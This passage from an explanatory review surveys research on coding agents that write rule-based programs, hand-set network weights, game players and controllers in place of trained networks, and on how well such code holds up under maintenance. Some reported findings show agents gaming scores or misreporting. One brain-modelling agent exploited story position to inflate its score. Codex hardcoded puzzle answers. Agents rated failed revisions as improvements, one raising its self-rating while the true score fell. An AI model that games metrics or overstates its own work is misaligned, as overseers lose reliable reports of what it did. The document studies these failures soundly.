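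Kovács and colleagues then had a second model direct the revisions and periodically merge or delete redundant rules. After eight rounds, nine rules were left, with scores of 81.7 and 47.8. They ran each version once, and scores vary by about 3 points between runs, so the nine rules did about as well as the 36. This is a small example of the consolidation that Weng recommends. However, nine rules aren't necessarily four times easier to read than 36, because one pattern can contain a long list of alternatives.

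They also tried repairing the rule base, which had about twenty rules, with corrections in plain English. A rule for quantities was matching case numbers such as 1432/03, so they told the system never to match that form. They gave similar one-sentence corrections for two other types. The whole repair took 92 seconds and raised F1 for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. But the score for demographic details, which nobody had asked the system to change, fell slightly, from 40.4 to 37.7.

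On 200 questions from bank customers, RuleChef's 126 rules covered 62.5% and were almost always right about those. A bank could use the rules for those questions and send the rest to a language model. Kumar and colleagues later ran both RuleChef and CLIPPER on questions of this kind with the same cheap model. With 200 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. RuleChef labelled only about half the questions, and Kumar and colleagues gave the others the most common label. Much of the difference therefore comes from questions RuleChef had left unlabelled.

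### Networks with weights that an agent wrote

An agent can also write the weights of a small neural network instead of training it. This is called weight-space programming, a name that *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces to a November 2026 post by MIT researchers. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta and colleagues asked Claude agents to write readable weights for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each agent wrote the weights in code, saw its score on 200 examples, and revised them for 30 to 50 rounds.

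All 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 on 13 exact tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, scored 100% on 2,000 new examples. The agents mostly translated textbook methods into network weights. One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing them with their difference and the smaller of the two. From 84 and 36 it gets 48 and 36, then 12 and 36, 24 and 12, 12 and 12, and finally 0 and 12, so the answer is 12. Three artificial neurons carry out each step, and the network performs 1,000 steps.

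The agents also made these networks much smaller after getting them to work. The median size of the smallest perfect network was 166 parameters with Opus, 41,600 with the weaker Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 with Haiku 5.5. All three models could usually solve the tasks, but only Opus reliably found compact solutions.

Language tasks have no textbook method to copy. The best network for judging sentiment used 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a word such as "not". Opus used about 400 keyword patterns to sort questions by the kind of answer they need, and got 87.3% right. One of its rules classifies a "what is" question as a request for a description if the question is under 17 characters long. On a third task, recognising paraphrases, the network did worse than always giving the most common answer.

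The researchers tested readability by having Opus describe each network in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt networks scored 100% on every exact task, but so did networks that Opus wrote without a description, since it could already multiply and sort. Size is a better guide to whether the descriptions helped, since the rebuilt networks had about 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while those written without a description had about 2,000 times as many. Both the describer and the rebuilder were language models, so the test doesn't measure how well a person would understand the networks.

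In a longer experiment, agents spent 600 rounds writing a program that turns images into features for predicting activity in the visual cortex. The last step, linking those features to brain scans, was learned through a conventional statistical fit. Between rounds 87 and 600, the program grew from 373 to 865 lines, and the correlation between its predictions and the measured activity rose from 0.467 to 0.488. Versions rebuilt from 200-word descriptions scored between 0.445 and 0.470 throughout. The descriptions captured most of what the program did but missed the late improvements, which had taken hundreds of lines.

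Some late improvements may not have been worth keeping. In a similar experiment on responses to sound, changes after round 170 raised the correlation by 0.004 for the patient whose data guided the search. For five other patients, the effect ranged from −0.002 to +0.001.

Readable code did help researchers catch one serious error, which would have looked like a breakthrough from the score alone. While an agent was modelling brain responses to spoken stories, its score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, well above the 0.079 that the researchers got using GPT-2 XL, a trained language model. They read the new code and found that it tracked how far into the story each word came. Brain signals started high and ended low in every scan, whatever the story was about, and the agent had exploited this.

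Agents may gain little by writing weights instead of ordinary code, though. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) gave models the source code of 20 unpublished games and asked them to write players that could handle new levels. When the models wrote weights for a fixed network, the best one solved 56% of the test episodes, while Python programs by the four strongest models solved 97–100%. When these four models could design their own networks, they solved 68–90%, but 93% of the weights were exactly zero and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann concludes that these networks are programs in network form.

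### From a dozen rules to thousands

A set of 14 rules has 91 pairs, few enough for a patient reader to check them all, while XCON's rules had about 19 million. CLIPPER's rules also interact more simply than XCON's. They only add to a score and don't change the facts that other rules use, so a chain of events like the one that spoiled order B can't happen, however many rules there are.

The rules depend on one another through their weights, because the harness calculates each weight after earlier rules have changed how much each example counts. If a lender removes marital status from the income rule, that rule will cover many more people, and both its weight and the later weights will be wrong. The lender can start again without the marital-status column for $0.04, but the model may write quite different rules, and someone has to review them all. That might take an hour for 14 rules, but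 it would be a major project for several thousand.

The calculator task came closest to needing a large rule base. CLIPPER ran six rounds for each of the 55 calculators, so it could write up to 330 rules, but it chose the wrong calculator for more than 70% of the notes. Each calculator had its own rules, so a 56th should be easy to add, but the program might then choose it for notes it had assigned to other calculators, even if their rules stayed the same, because it picks whichever calculator scores highest. Kumar and colleagues didn't test adding a calculator.

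The eight tables are also a favourable sample, because other researchers had already selected them as suitable for interpretable models. A few conditions provide much of the available information about income or customer loyalty, and more rules add little, but that may not be true of driving or medicine. The tables stayed the same during the experiments, whereas DEC revised about 12 rules every working day.

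## Written programs against learned networks in games, control and images

A program that plays a game has to choose thousands of actions in a row, each of which changes the situation it faces next, whereas CLIPPER's classifiers handle each case separately. Engineers usually handle such tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training adjusts its weights to favour those that earned more reward. Coding agents have now written programs for many of these tasks.

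### Breakout, from 387 points to 864

Weng maintains EnvPool, a collection of simulated games, and wanted to check that the games were working. Running a neural network for every check took too much compute, so Weng asked OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.4, to write rule-based players.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent found the paddle and ball by colour, then used their positions to work out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory stored them. Its first program predicted where the ball would come down and moved the paddle there. It scored 99, and the agent then improved it in stages:

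1. A better version scored 387. It kept returning the ball, but the ball settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks.
2. The agent found the loop by examining a video and a log of the last few dozen steps. It added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim by up to 12 pixels after 1,024 steps without a point. This knocks the ball out of its loop, and the score rose to 507.
3. The paddle was drifting away from fast, low balls because it aimed too far ahead of them. The agent limited the aim to three steps ahead, and the score rose to 839.
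4. Late in the game, the rule from stage 2 could pull the paddle out of position. The agent made the shift shrink as the ball came closer and corrected for a short delay in the paddle's movement. The program then scored 864, the maximum, in all three test games.

The agent also tried many changes that had no effect. It later replaced the part that read the console's memory with one that found the objects in the screen image, and this version reached a score of 864 after seven games. Weng warns against describing this as learning Breakout from images in seven games, because the agent had already worked out the rules for moving the paddle.

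A written program has scored 864 in Breakout, the maximum, so no learned network can beat it. Breakout suits written programs, though, because it has a few brightly coloured objects that move in straight lines.

### A walking robot that consults the simulator

Ant is a simulated robot with four legs and eight motorised joints. The agent first wrote a gait that moves each joint in a repeating wave, and this program averaged about 2,290 points. Steering corrections and more complicated waves raised the average to about 3,160. A broad search for better parameter values for the gait didn't reliably help.

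The agent then added planning. At every step, the program tries dozens of small changes to the gait in its own copy of the MuJoCo physics simulator. It picks the sequence of changes with the best predicted result and carries out the first one. After further tuning, the program averaged about 6,000 points over five runs, which Weng says is in the common range for trained networks.

Nearly half of that score came after the program began using a simulator. One version compared 48 sequences of eight actions, which takes 384 simulated steps for every real one. Its five test runs would have needed about 1.9 million simulated steps, but Weng's log adds only 5,000 steps for them. A network trained in the usual way acts without a simulator. On a real robot, the program would need an accurate physics model and a computer fast enough to run it dozens of times between movements.

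Planning also means that a reader can follow the program's procedure but can't tell from the text what the robot will do next, because that depends on how the simulated trials turn out.

### Atari results without choosing the games

To test the method beyond a few good examples, Weng ran it on all 57 games of a standard Atari collection. For each game, three runs used screen images and three used the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs, all without human help. Weng compared the method with two implementations of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. On the human-normalised scale, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of a human tester.

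| Median across the 57 games | Programs | PPO networks |
|---|---|---|
| After about 1 million steps | 0.32 from images, 0.26 from memory | Clearly lower |
| After about 10 million steps | 0.81 from images, 0.59 from memory | 0.88 and 0.92 |
| Using the better input type for each game | 0.83 | 0.80 and 0.98 |
| Using the best single run for each game | 1.18 | No equivalent figure |

The programs improved much faster at first, but the networks had passed them by 10 million steps. The figure of 1.18 is the least informative because it takes the best of six runs for each game, which raises the score even if the method is no better. The networks were far ahead in some games, including Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner, while the programs did relatively well in others, such as Centipede, Skiing and Tennis.

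Weng's comparison in game steps also leaves out the computing that the agents used to read logs, examine videos and write code. The early lead therefore matters most where each trial is expensive, as it would be with a real machine, and less in an Atari game that a computer can run thousands of times.

The test conditions also helped the programs. Researchers often make Atari games repeat the player's last action at random, so that a program can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Weng's runs didn't use these random repeats. The scripted route through Montezuma's Revenge earned 400 points in 1,769 steps from one particular start, and a single random repeat could have disrupted every later move. The medians don't show how many of the other programs also depended on the game being repeatable. Rerunning the finished programs with random repeats would be an easy way to find out.

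Other researchers have made the perception part of the task easier. In *Code to Control* (2026), separate software turns each Atari frame into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so the agent's program doesn't have to find them in the image.

### Twelve programming contests

Atari games come with fixed, fairly simple opponents. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tested agents against human programmers in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, using 12 games from Tsinghua University's annual programming competition and 1,920 programs that contestants had submitted. The study compares agents with people who write the same kind of program, but it doesn't compare programs with networks.

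Each agent got the rules, documentation and one contestant's program. It could play up to 128 test matches against opponents of its choice, study the replays, and measure its program against the whole pool up to 16 times. Its best measurement became its final result. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in six of the twelve games, and none of the seven models took first place in the other six.

To compare how complicated the games were, Yang and colleagues rewrote all the rules in one formal language and counted the elements. By this measure chess has 1,551. Agents took first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules and in only one of the other six, which suggests that complicated rules are a problem for them. But the games also differed in how many opponents an agent had to beat:

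| Game | Length of rules | Programs in pool | Best agent's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 |
| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 |
| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 |
| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 |
| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 |
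| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 |

The six games with the shortest rules also have the six smallest pools, with an average of 98 programs compared with 222 in the other games. First place is harder to reach in a large pool because it is more likely to contain an exceptional program.

Imagining the larger pools cut at random to 98 programs gives a rough way to separate the two explanations. In Dorado, only one program ranked above the best agent, so there is about a 70% chance that the cut would remove it and put the agent first. The chance of the agent coming first is about 8% in Miracle, 5% in AntWar2 and close to zero in Generals and LOTA. On average, the agents would gain about one of the five first places they missed in these games.

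So the number of opponents probably doesn't explain most of the pattern. Their quality still might, because a contest that attracts more entries may also attract better programmers, but twelve games are too few to tell. The misses were fairly narrow. Even in LOTA, where the agents did worst, the best agent ranked above 93% of the programs.

More practice helped only a little. Yang and colleagues tripled the number of matches and evaluations for one model, GLM-5.3, in four games where it had fallen short. Its best result stayed the same in two games and improved in the other two, but it didn't reach first place in any. In Miracle it rose from 26th to 19th. The same model came 15th in Miracle in a separate experiment with the usual number of matches and evaluations, so luck may matter as much as the extra practice.

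Better feedback made a clearer difference. GLM-5.3 came first in Pacman when it could study replays, but 11th when it learned only whether it had won each test match. It also did worse without replays in the other two games tested. Replays let an agent find specific faults. In Dorado, for example, GLM-5.3 found that its program still counted dead miners as occupying their mines. It fixed this, then concentrated upgrades on two of its characters, and rose from 41st to second.

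If-then rules and hand-weighted scores made up 79% of the finished programs' decision-making code on average. Few programs searched much through possible future moves, the method Sutton credits for the strongest early chess programs. The agents developed their programs against the same pool of opponents that determined their rank, so the results don't show how well the programs would do against new opponents.

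### Controlling fluids with a few lines of arithmetic

The closest contest between programs and trained networks comes from engineering. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, compared the two on 13 simulated problems, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder by blowing small jets of fluid from its surface. They gave each agent the same number of simulator steps as each network. They also barred agents from copying the simulator to look ahead, the method that earned the Ant program much of its score.

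The best program beat the best network on eight problems, matched it on two and lost on three. The researchers chose the best from up to four agents and three training methods. In the only three-dimensional problem, turbulent flow along a channel, the program cut drag by almost 40% and the best network by about 30%. On the cylinder problem, the program did slightly worse than the best network. When the researchers extended the test from 80 steps to 400, the PPO network lost control of the flow, while the program and another network stayed stable.

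One of the programs controls a film of liquid running down a surface, using five jets to flatten the waves. For each jet, it reads the flow rate at a series of points just upstream, where the normal value is 1, and combines four measurements:

σ = μ − 0.58s + 0.92κ − 0.23ℓ

Here μ is the average difference from normal and ℓ is the difference at the last point. The slope s is the last value minus the first. The curvature κ is the middle value minus the average of the two ends, so it is positive when a hump of liquid is passing. The command for jet number j is then

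command = −0.35 × 0.95ʲ × (σ from 11 steps ago) + 0.03

The minus sign makes the jet push against the wave, and the delay gives the wave time to reach the jet. The agent included the delay without being told to. The program ignores very small commands and smooths the rest by mixing 16% of each new command with 84% of the previous one.

An engineer can check this reasoning against the physics and adapt it. To control ten jets instead of five, an agent kept the same formula and changed four settings, including the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8. After about 500 practice runs, the adapted program did better than the best network. As with the scheduling program, the text doesn't explain the exact numbers.

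Extra measurements didn't necessarily help. When Garnier and colleagues gave an agent measurements from the whole flow around the cylinder, its best program scored −0.33, compared with −0.12 for the program using the original sensors. The channel program did handle measurements from every point on both walls, by applying the same short formula at each point.

The main agent, Codex, used about $12 of computing per problem, so cost wasn't an obstacle. These results are the strongest evidence that written programs can replace networks in some kinds of control. They may not carry over to tasks with photographs as input, because the programs in these tests received measurements that already had a clear physical meaning.

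### Fifty thousand lines of chess features

One way to handle more complicated input is to have a language model write many small measuring functions, called features, and let a conventional learning method combine them. A commenter on Skalse's post had suggested something similar for chess, with a network doing the combining. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, did it without a network. Their more successful method, run mostly by ordinary code, works like this:

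1. Start a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the features, and find the branch with the most errors.
2. Give the language model the questions that lead to that branch, with some examples if they can be written as text, and ask for new features that would separate the examples.
3. Add the question that splits the branch best, and repeat up to 1,000 times.
4. Use the resulting features to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of 500 decision trees.

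The features are often sensible. To tell a handwritten 5 from an 8, for instance, the model wrote 30 lines of code that count the loose ends of the pen strokes, since an 8 is made of closed loops. These are the best results with GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025:

| Task | Forest with code features | Forest with raw input | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same chess move as a strong engine | 33.5% | 14.5% | 30.3% with 50 million positions, 58.5% with 500 million |
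| Recognising handwritten digits | 96.9% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Recognising items of clothing | 88.5% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Detecting AI-written text (F1) | 98.8 | Not tested | 99.0 |

In chess, the forest did slightly better with 200,000 positions than a network with 250 times as many. But the forest gained almost nothing from additional positions, while the network kept improving, so more data would favour the network.

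The image results are less impressive than they look, because the pictures are tiny and greyscale and a forest that uses raw pixels already does well on them. Adding the code features raised its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on digits and 0.2 on clothing. On digits, the forest with code features still made about 2.6 times as many errors as the best network. The language model wrote the features from the class names without seeing the pictures, so a current agent that could examine its mistakes would probably do better.

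On text, the program nearly matched the best detector, partly by relying on punctuation. Two of its three most important features measured the share of quotation marks that were curly and the share of the text inside brackets. Human writers in this collection tended to use all curly or all straight quotation marks, while the AI texts often mixed them. This shortcut was visible because the program's features were readable, but a network might have learned it without anyone noticing. A detector that relies on it could fail as soon as someone reformats the text.

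These programs contain no neural network, but they are hard to follow. The largest chess program had up to 50,000 lines of feature code, and 500 trees combined the results. Poesia and Sampaio used SHAP values to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Rudin criticised this kind of explanation, which is separate from the model, but here it at least points to features that a person can read.

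### Medical images with and without networks

In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the same agents to solve the same segmentation problems with and without neural networks. Segmentation means marking the exact area of an organ, blood vessel or tumour in a scan. The agents worked without human help on 13 tasks, using labelled scans and an ordinary processor. For comparison, the researchers trained nnU-Net, a specialist network, on a graphics processor.

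The Dice score measures how well the marked area matches the correct one. It is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. If both areas cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. These are the averages for the best program on each task:

| Tasks | Agents without neural networks, up to 4 hours | Agents with neural networks, up to 8 hours | nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
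| Nine with flat (2D) images | 0.494 (82% of nnU-Net) | 0.602 (99%) | 0.605 |
| Four with 3D scans | 0.685 (88%) | 0.664 (85%) | 0.779 |

On the 2D tasks, allowing neural networks raised the score in all 22 direct comparisons. Agents had less time to write the programs without networks, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because they finished half of them within 1.8 hours of a four-hour limit. The gap varied widely. On a chamber of the fetal heart, an agent's program without networks scored 0.749, better than nnU-Net's 0.719. On abnormal masses inside the heart, the best such program scored 0.483 and nnU-Net 0.804.

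Programs without networks scored higher on average in 3D, mostly because the agents had too little computing power for training networks. Training nnU-Net on a 3D task took a median of 27 hours on a graphics processor, while the agents had to train their networks within eight hours on a much slower chip. Their networks still did slightly better on two of the four tasks, and the other programs' average lead came entirely from two brain tumour tasks. With enough computing power, nnU-Net beat the programs without networks on all four tasks.

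It also isn't clear how readable those programs were. Cao and colleagues call them "classical", which they define only as having no neural networks, and don't say whether agents could train other models, such as the random forests in the chess experiment. The 82% figure therefore measures what agents can do without neural networks, and the figure for readable code may be lower. Other comparisons have the same ambiguity. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, for example, agents may build their control programs from decision trees or regression models when they have recorded data to fit.

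### Revising a mask without knowing the score

An agent writing a segmentation program can check each version against labelled scans, but once the program is in use, new scans have no labels. Cao and colleagues tested whether agents could still improve the program's results by looking at them.

The researchers took 14 finished programs, ten of them without neural networks, and had agents revise the masks, or marked areas, that the programs produced on the test scans. Each agent could view a mask drawn over the scan and edit it, for up to five rounds. In one version of the test, the agent relied on its own judgement. In the other, the researchers also told it the true Dice score after each round, but never showed it the correct mask.

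The average score rose from 0.659 to 0.689 when the agents used their own judgement and to 0.790 when they knew the true score. With the score, they repaired 85% of the masks that had started below 0.5, compared with 30% without it. Nearly all of the difference came from producing better masks rather than choosing better among existing ones.

The agents were poor judges of their own changes. In a larger set of reviews, they rated 91% of their revised results as improvements, but only half were. In one case, an agent raised its rating of its work from 45 to 65 out of 100 while the true score fell from 0.85 to 0.46. Four extra rounds without access to the true score raised it by 0.004 on average, while four rounds with access raised it by 0.119.

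The agents also had an hour to build their own estimator of the Dice score from labelled scans. The estimator could separate scans with good masks from scans with bad ones, but it was much worse at ranking different masks for the same scan, which an agent needs to do when deciding whether to keep a change. In the median case, it closed none of the gap between working with and without the true score.

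The score of 0.790 was higher than nnU-Net's 0.765 on the same scans, but it doesn't show that the agents' programs were better than the network, because the agents received information about the correct answer for every test scan and nnU-Net didn't. The agents also edited each result themselves, so a language model took part in every decision. The experiment does show how much agents depend on outside feedback. Breakout supplied that feedback automatically, and a pathologist supplied it in the Sydney laboratories. An agent that maintains an image program will need a steady supply of newly labelled images, or it may make the program worse and mistake the change for an improvement.

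### Recognising pictures without a network

Weng couldn't imagine an agent solving ImageNet in plain Python, and later work has given little reason to disagree. Agents do very well on artificial pictures, though. *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 500 visual puzzles designed for video-generating networks and had them write programs that draw the answers as videos. The best three agents scored between 0.893 and 0.923. The best video network scored 0.670, even though its developers had trained it on the same types of puzzle.

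However, some of these programs did no recognition. One puzzle involved choosing the next circle in a growing series. Claude Code wrote a program that measured the circles at 21, 39 and 57 pixels wide, calculated that the next should be 75, and looked for it among the options. Codex worked out the answer first, then wrote a program that highlighted a fixed position on the screen. Both answers were correct, but Codex's program would highlight the same position in any other puzzle.

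Luo and colleagues checked whether the successful programs had fixed answers by running each one on a different puzzle of the same type. About 61% of Claude Code's programs and 35% of Codex's computed their answers from the new picture. Most of the rest had fixed answers or fell in between. In a program with a fixed answer, the learned network inside the agent has done the recognition, and the program only records the result. The puzzles also have flat colours and exact shapes, which code can measure easily. Luo and colleagues doubt that the results would carry over to real scenes, where objects have texture and shadows and partly hide one another.

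Photographs are still much harder. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), agents wrote the weights of small networks to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, such as cats and lorries. The results are networks rather than written programs, but the agent similarly has to specify by hand what to look for. Claude Opus 5.5 got between 21% and 28% right with eight network designs, and Claude Fable 5.2 got just under 30% with one of them. Guessing would get 10%, and ordinary trained networks have exceeded 90% for years.

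A shortage of examples doesn't explain the result. In one version, ordinary code first sorted small patches of the photographs into 128 visual types, and the agent decided how much each type should count towards each class. With 192 photographs per class, the agent got 29.7% right. A classifier trained on the same kind of input got 31.7% with only 100 labelled photographs and 58.7% with 45,000. The paper concludes that agents would need to start from parts of an image that a language model can name. Agents could do this with the ball in Breakout and the hump in a film of liquid, but a patch of fur six pixels wide has no obvious name.

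At least one developer is still trying to classify images without neural networks. The post *Phase 2 of my heuristic-learning ImageNet-10 experiment* describes using Claude Code and Codex to improve such a classifier, inspired by Weng's work. ImageNet-10 has ten classes, while the standard ImageNet test has 1,000, including many dog breeds whose differences most people would struggle to describe.

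## What happens when agents keep extending their own work

The agent that wrote the Breakout program revised it many times, but always for the same game. Programs in daily use also have to take on new jobs, as XCON did whenever DEC released a new machine, and each new job has to fit into the existing code. The best evidence on how well agents do this comes from ordinary software, such as search tools and web services, rather than from programs that replace learned networks.

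### Thirty-six programs that grow in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems that arrive in stages, called checkpoints, with 196 in total. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scattered Python-specific code through its first version has to rewrite much of it, while an agent that kept each language in its own module mostly has to add modules.

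At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new session with its own earlier code and a description of what the program should now do. The agent chooses the design and has to build later versions on it. It has no memory of earlier sessions and never sees the tests, so it has to work out the edge cases from the description. That makes the benchmark harder than Breakout or the programming contests, where agents could measure each version against the real score.

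A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake that the agent never repairs can fail all the later checkpoints. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% when only the tests for the new requirements counted. The best score was 67.3% when scoring counted only behaviour that the description stated or showed outright, so much of the difficulty lay in behaviour that the agent had to infer.

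The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the start of a problem to the end, and the pass rate on the explicitly described behaviour fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Later requirements may be harder, so these figures don't separate the effect of the agent's old code from that of the new task.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their first measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They give each function a complexity mass:

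mass = C × √L

Here L is the number of lines of code and C is the cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function. Each if-statement adds a path. Erosion is the total mass of the functions with C above 10, divided by the mass of the whole program.

Suppose a program has two functions. One has 12 paths and 100 lines, so its mass is 12 × 10 = 120. The other has 4 paths and 25 lines, so its mass is 4 × 5 = 20. Only the larger function is above the threshold, so erosion is 120/140, or about 0.86.

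An agent can easily lower the measure without simplifying the program. If it splits the larger function into two 50-line functions with 7 and 6 paths, erosion drops to zero, but the program makes the same decisions as before.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a loop that reimplements a built-in function.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In a program for managing computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the main function, which grew over eight checkpoints from 38 lines to 240 and from 13 paths to 92. The function accepts seven options, and the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each one instead of writing a single helper. Voyager showed the same habit of writing code for one specific case when it created a skill for mining exactly five coal ores.

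For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, most of whose history predates coding agents or involves people working alongside them. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, but it rose about five times as fast in the agents' programs, by 0.026 per checkpoint compared with a median of 0.005 between sampled commits (saved changes) in the human ones. This comparison is rough, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a commit may fix one line.

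Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02), while the number of lines of code had a weak negative one (−0.21). Length was also a much better predictor of the next checkpoint's cost, with a correlation of 0.50 compared with 0.17 for erosion. At this scale, program length seems to have hindered the agents more than erosion did, though neither measure is a good predictor of which change will fail.

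### Advice and measurements

Programmers call bulky, low-quality AI output "slop". Orlanski and colleagues tried an anti-slop prompt, which listed bad habits for the agent to avoid:

| Model | Erosion, usual prompt | Erosion, anti-slop prompt | Checkpoints solved, usual prompt | Checkpoints solved, anti-slop prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
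| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The agents started with cleaner code, but it generally decayed about as fast as before. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. A prompt that made agents write a plan first had similar effects, and the two prompts raised costs by 12% on average.

The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, still ranks GPT-5.5 first and lists none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's later models. But in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four newer models on 35 of the problems and found a way to stop erosion almost completely. Each time an agent changed code, ordinary software measured the functions it had just edited. The agent then got a short report listing every function with more than 6 paths, with a reminder to simplify them. A control group got the same reminder without the measurements.

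With the reminder alone, average erosion at the end ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the reports, it was close to zero for all four models. Naming a specific function at the moment of editing seems to work much better than general advice, at least on the quantity the reports measure.

Some of the improvement came from splitting functions up, as with the 12-path function. When Chapados and colleagues merged helper functions used only once back into the code that called them, just 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. But total branching in those models' programs fell by 14–21%, so the agents had also simplified some of the code.

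The tidier programs were no more correct. When the reports also covered untested lines, the average share of hidden tests passed fell by 1.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Chapados and colleagues suspect that the benefit will appear only in much larger programs, and note that pass rates on these problems are now near their ceiling. They counted the share of tests passed at the end of a problem, a far easier standard than passing all of them, so the newer models' scores can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 14.8%.

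### Mistakes that nobody notices

Later changes may fail because the existing code is messy or because it is already wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of real Python projects. An agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own.

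Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they worked from their own code than when they worked from the developers' code. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, they succeeded 19.6% of the time from their own code and 33.6% from the developers' code.

In about two-thirds of cases, the agent's earlier work was already failing some of those tests, and the agent got everything working in only 1.9% of these cases. When the earlier work passed, the agent did about as well starting from its own code (56.6%) as from the developers' (54.3%). Inherited mistakes therefore explain the measured drop in success better than untidy code does. But half of these projects had under 1,750 lines, and the agents had made at most two earlier changes, so untidy code had little time to cause problems.

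In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) used longer sequences and newer models. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from 140 Python projects. Ten agents worked through each chain, starting a new session for every request without being told whether the previous request had succeeded. The agents completed 95% of individual requests, but their finished programs passed every test in only 51% of chains. In 39% of chains, they completed all 20 requests without breaking anything along the way.

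This doesn't mean that the agents' skill collapsed. If each request has a 95% chance of success, the chance of 20 successes in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so a completely steady agent would also fail most chains. Any maintainer who makes thousands of changes has this problem, human or not.

The agents' performance did get worse after a mistake. The columns give the success rate on the next request, according to how many earlier requests had failed:

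| Model | No failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% |

Chains with several failures probably contained harder requests, which exaggerates the pattern. But on the same requests, agents failed 9–19 points more often when they worked on broken code than when they started from the developers' code. When all the earlier requests had succeeded, every model did nearly as well on its own code as on human code, with a gap of less than 4 points. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' result.

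The agents usually wrote tests and stopped when they passed, but the tests often missed the same case as the code. Agents were no better at reviewing finished work. When Cuadron and Gupta asked them whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The agents that edited medical images had similarly overrated their own changes.

A little outside feedback helped. When agents were told only that verification had failed and given one chance to fix the problem, the share of chains they completed rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also raised, by 3–9 percentage points, the share of chains in which something that had worked broke. As with the Fan rule, a fix for one case sometimes broke another.

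*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) seems less favourable to agents. Across four benchmarks and four models, building on agent code lowered the success of the next change more often than building on human code did. Standard measures of code quality explained little of the difference. The clearest warning sign in the code was a subtle change in its behaviour. These findings are compatible with the other results, because code can pass every available test and still behave differently in a case no test covers.

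Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39% of Cuadron and Gupta's chains, Opus 5 completed 62% and Opus 5.5 completed 67%. The share of chains in which the model broke something that had worked fell from 42% to 28% and then 23%. Even the best model still left a third of the programs with at least one fault after 20 requests. The hidden tests that revealed these faults came from human developers.

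### Instructions that nobody deletes

Coding agents often start by reading a file of standing instructions, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The file might tell them to run the tests before saving a change or never to edit a certain folder. People and agents add to these files a line at a time, often after something has gone wrong, much as DEC's maintainers added rules to XCON.

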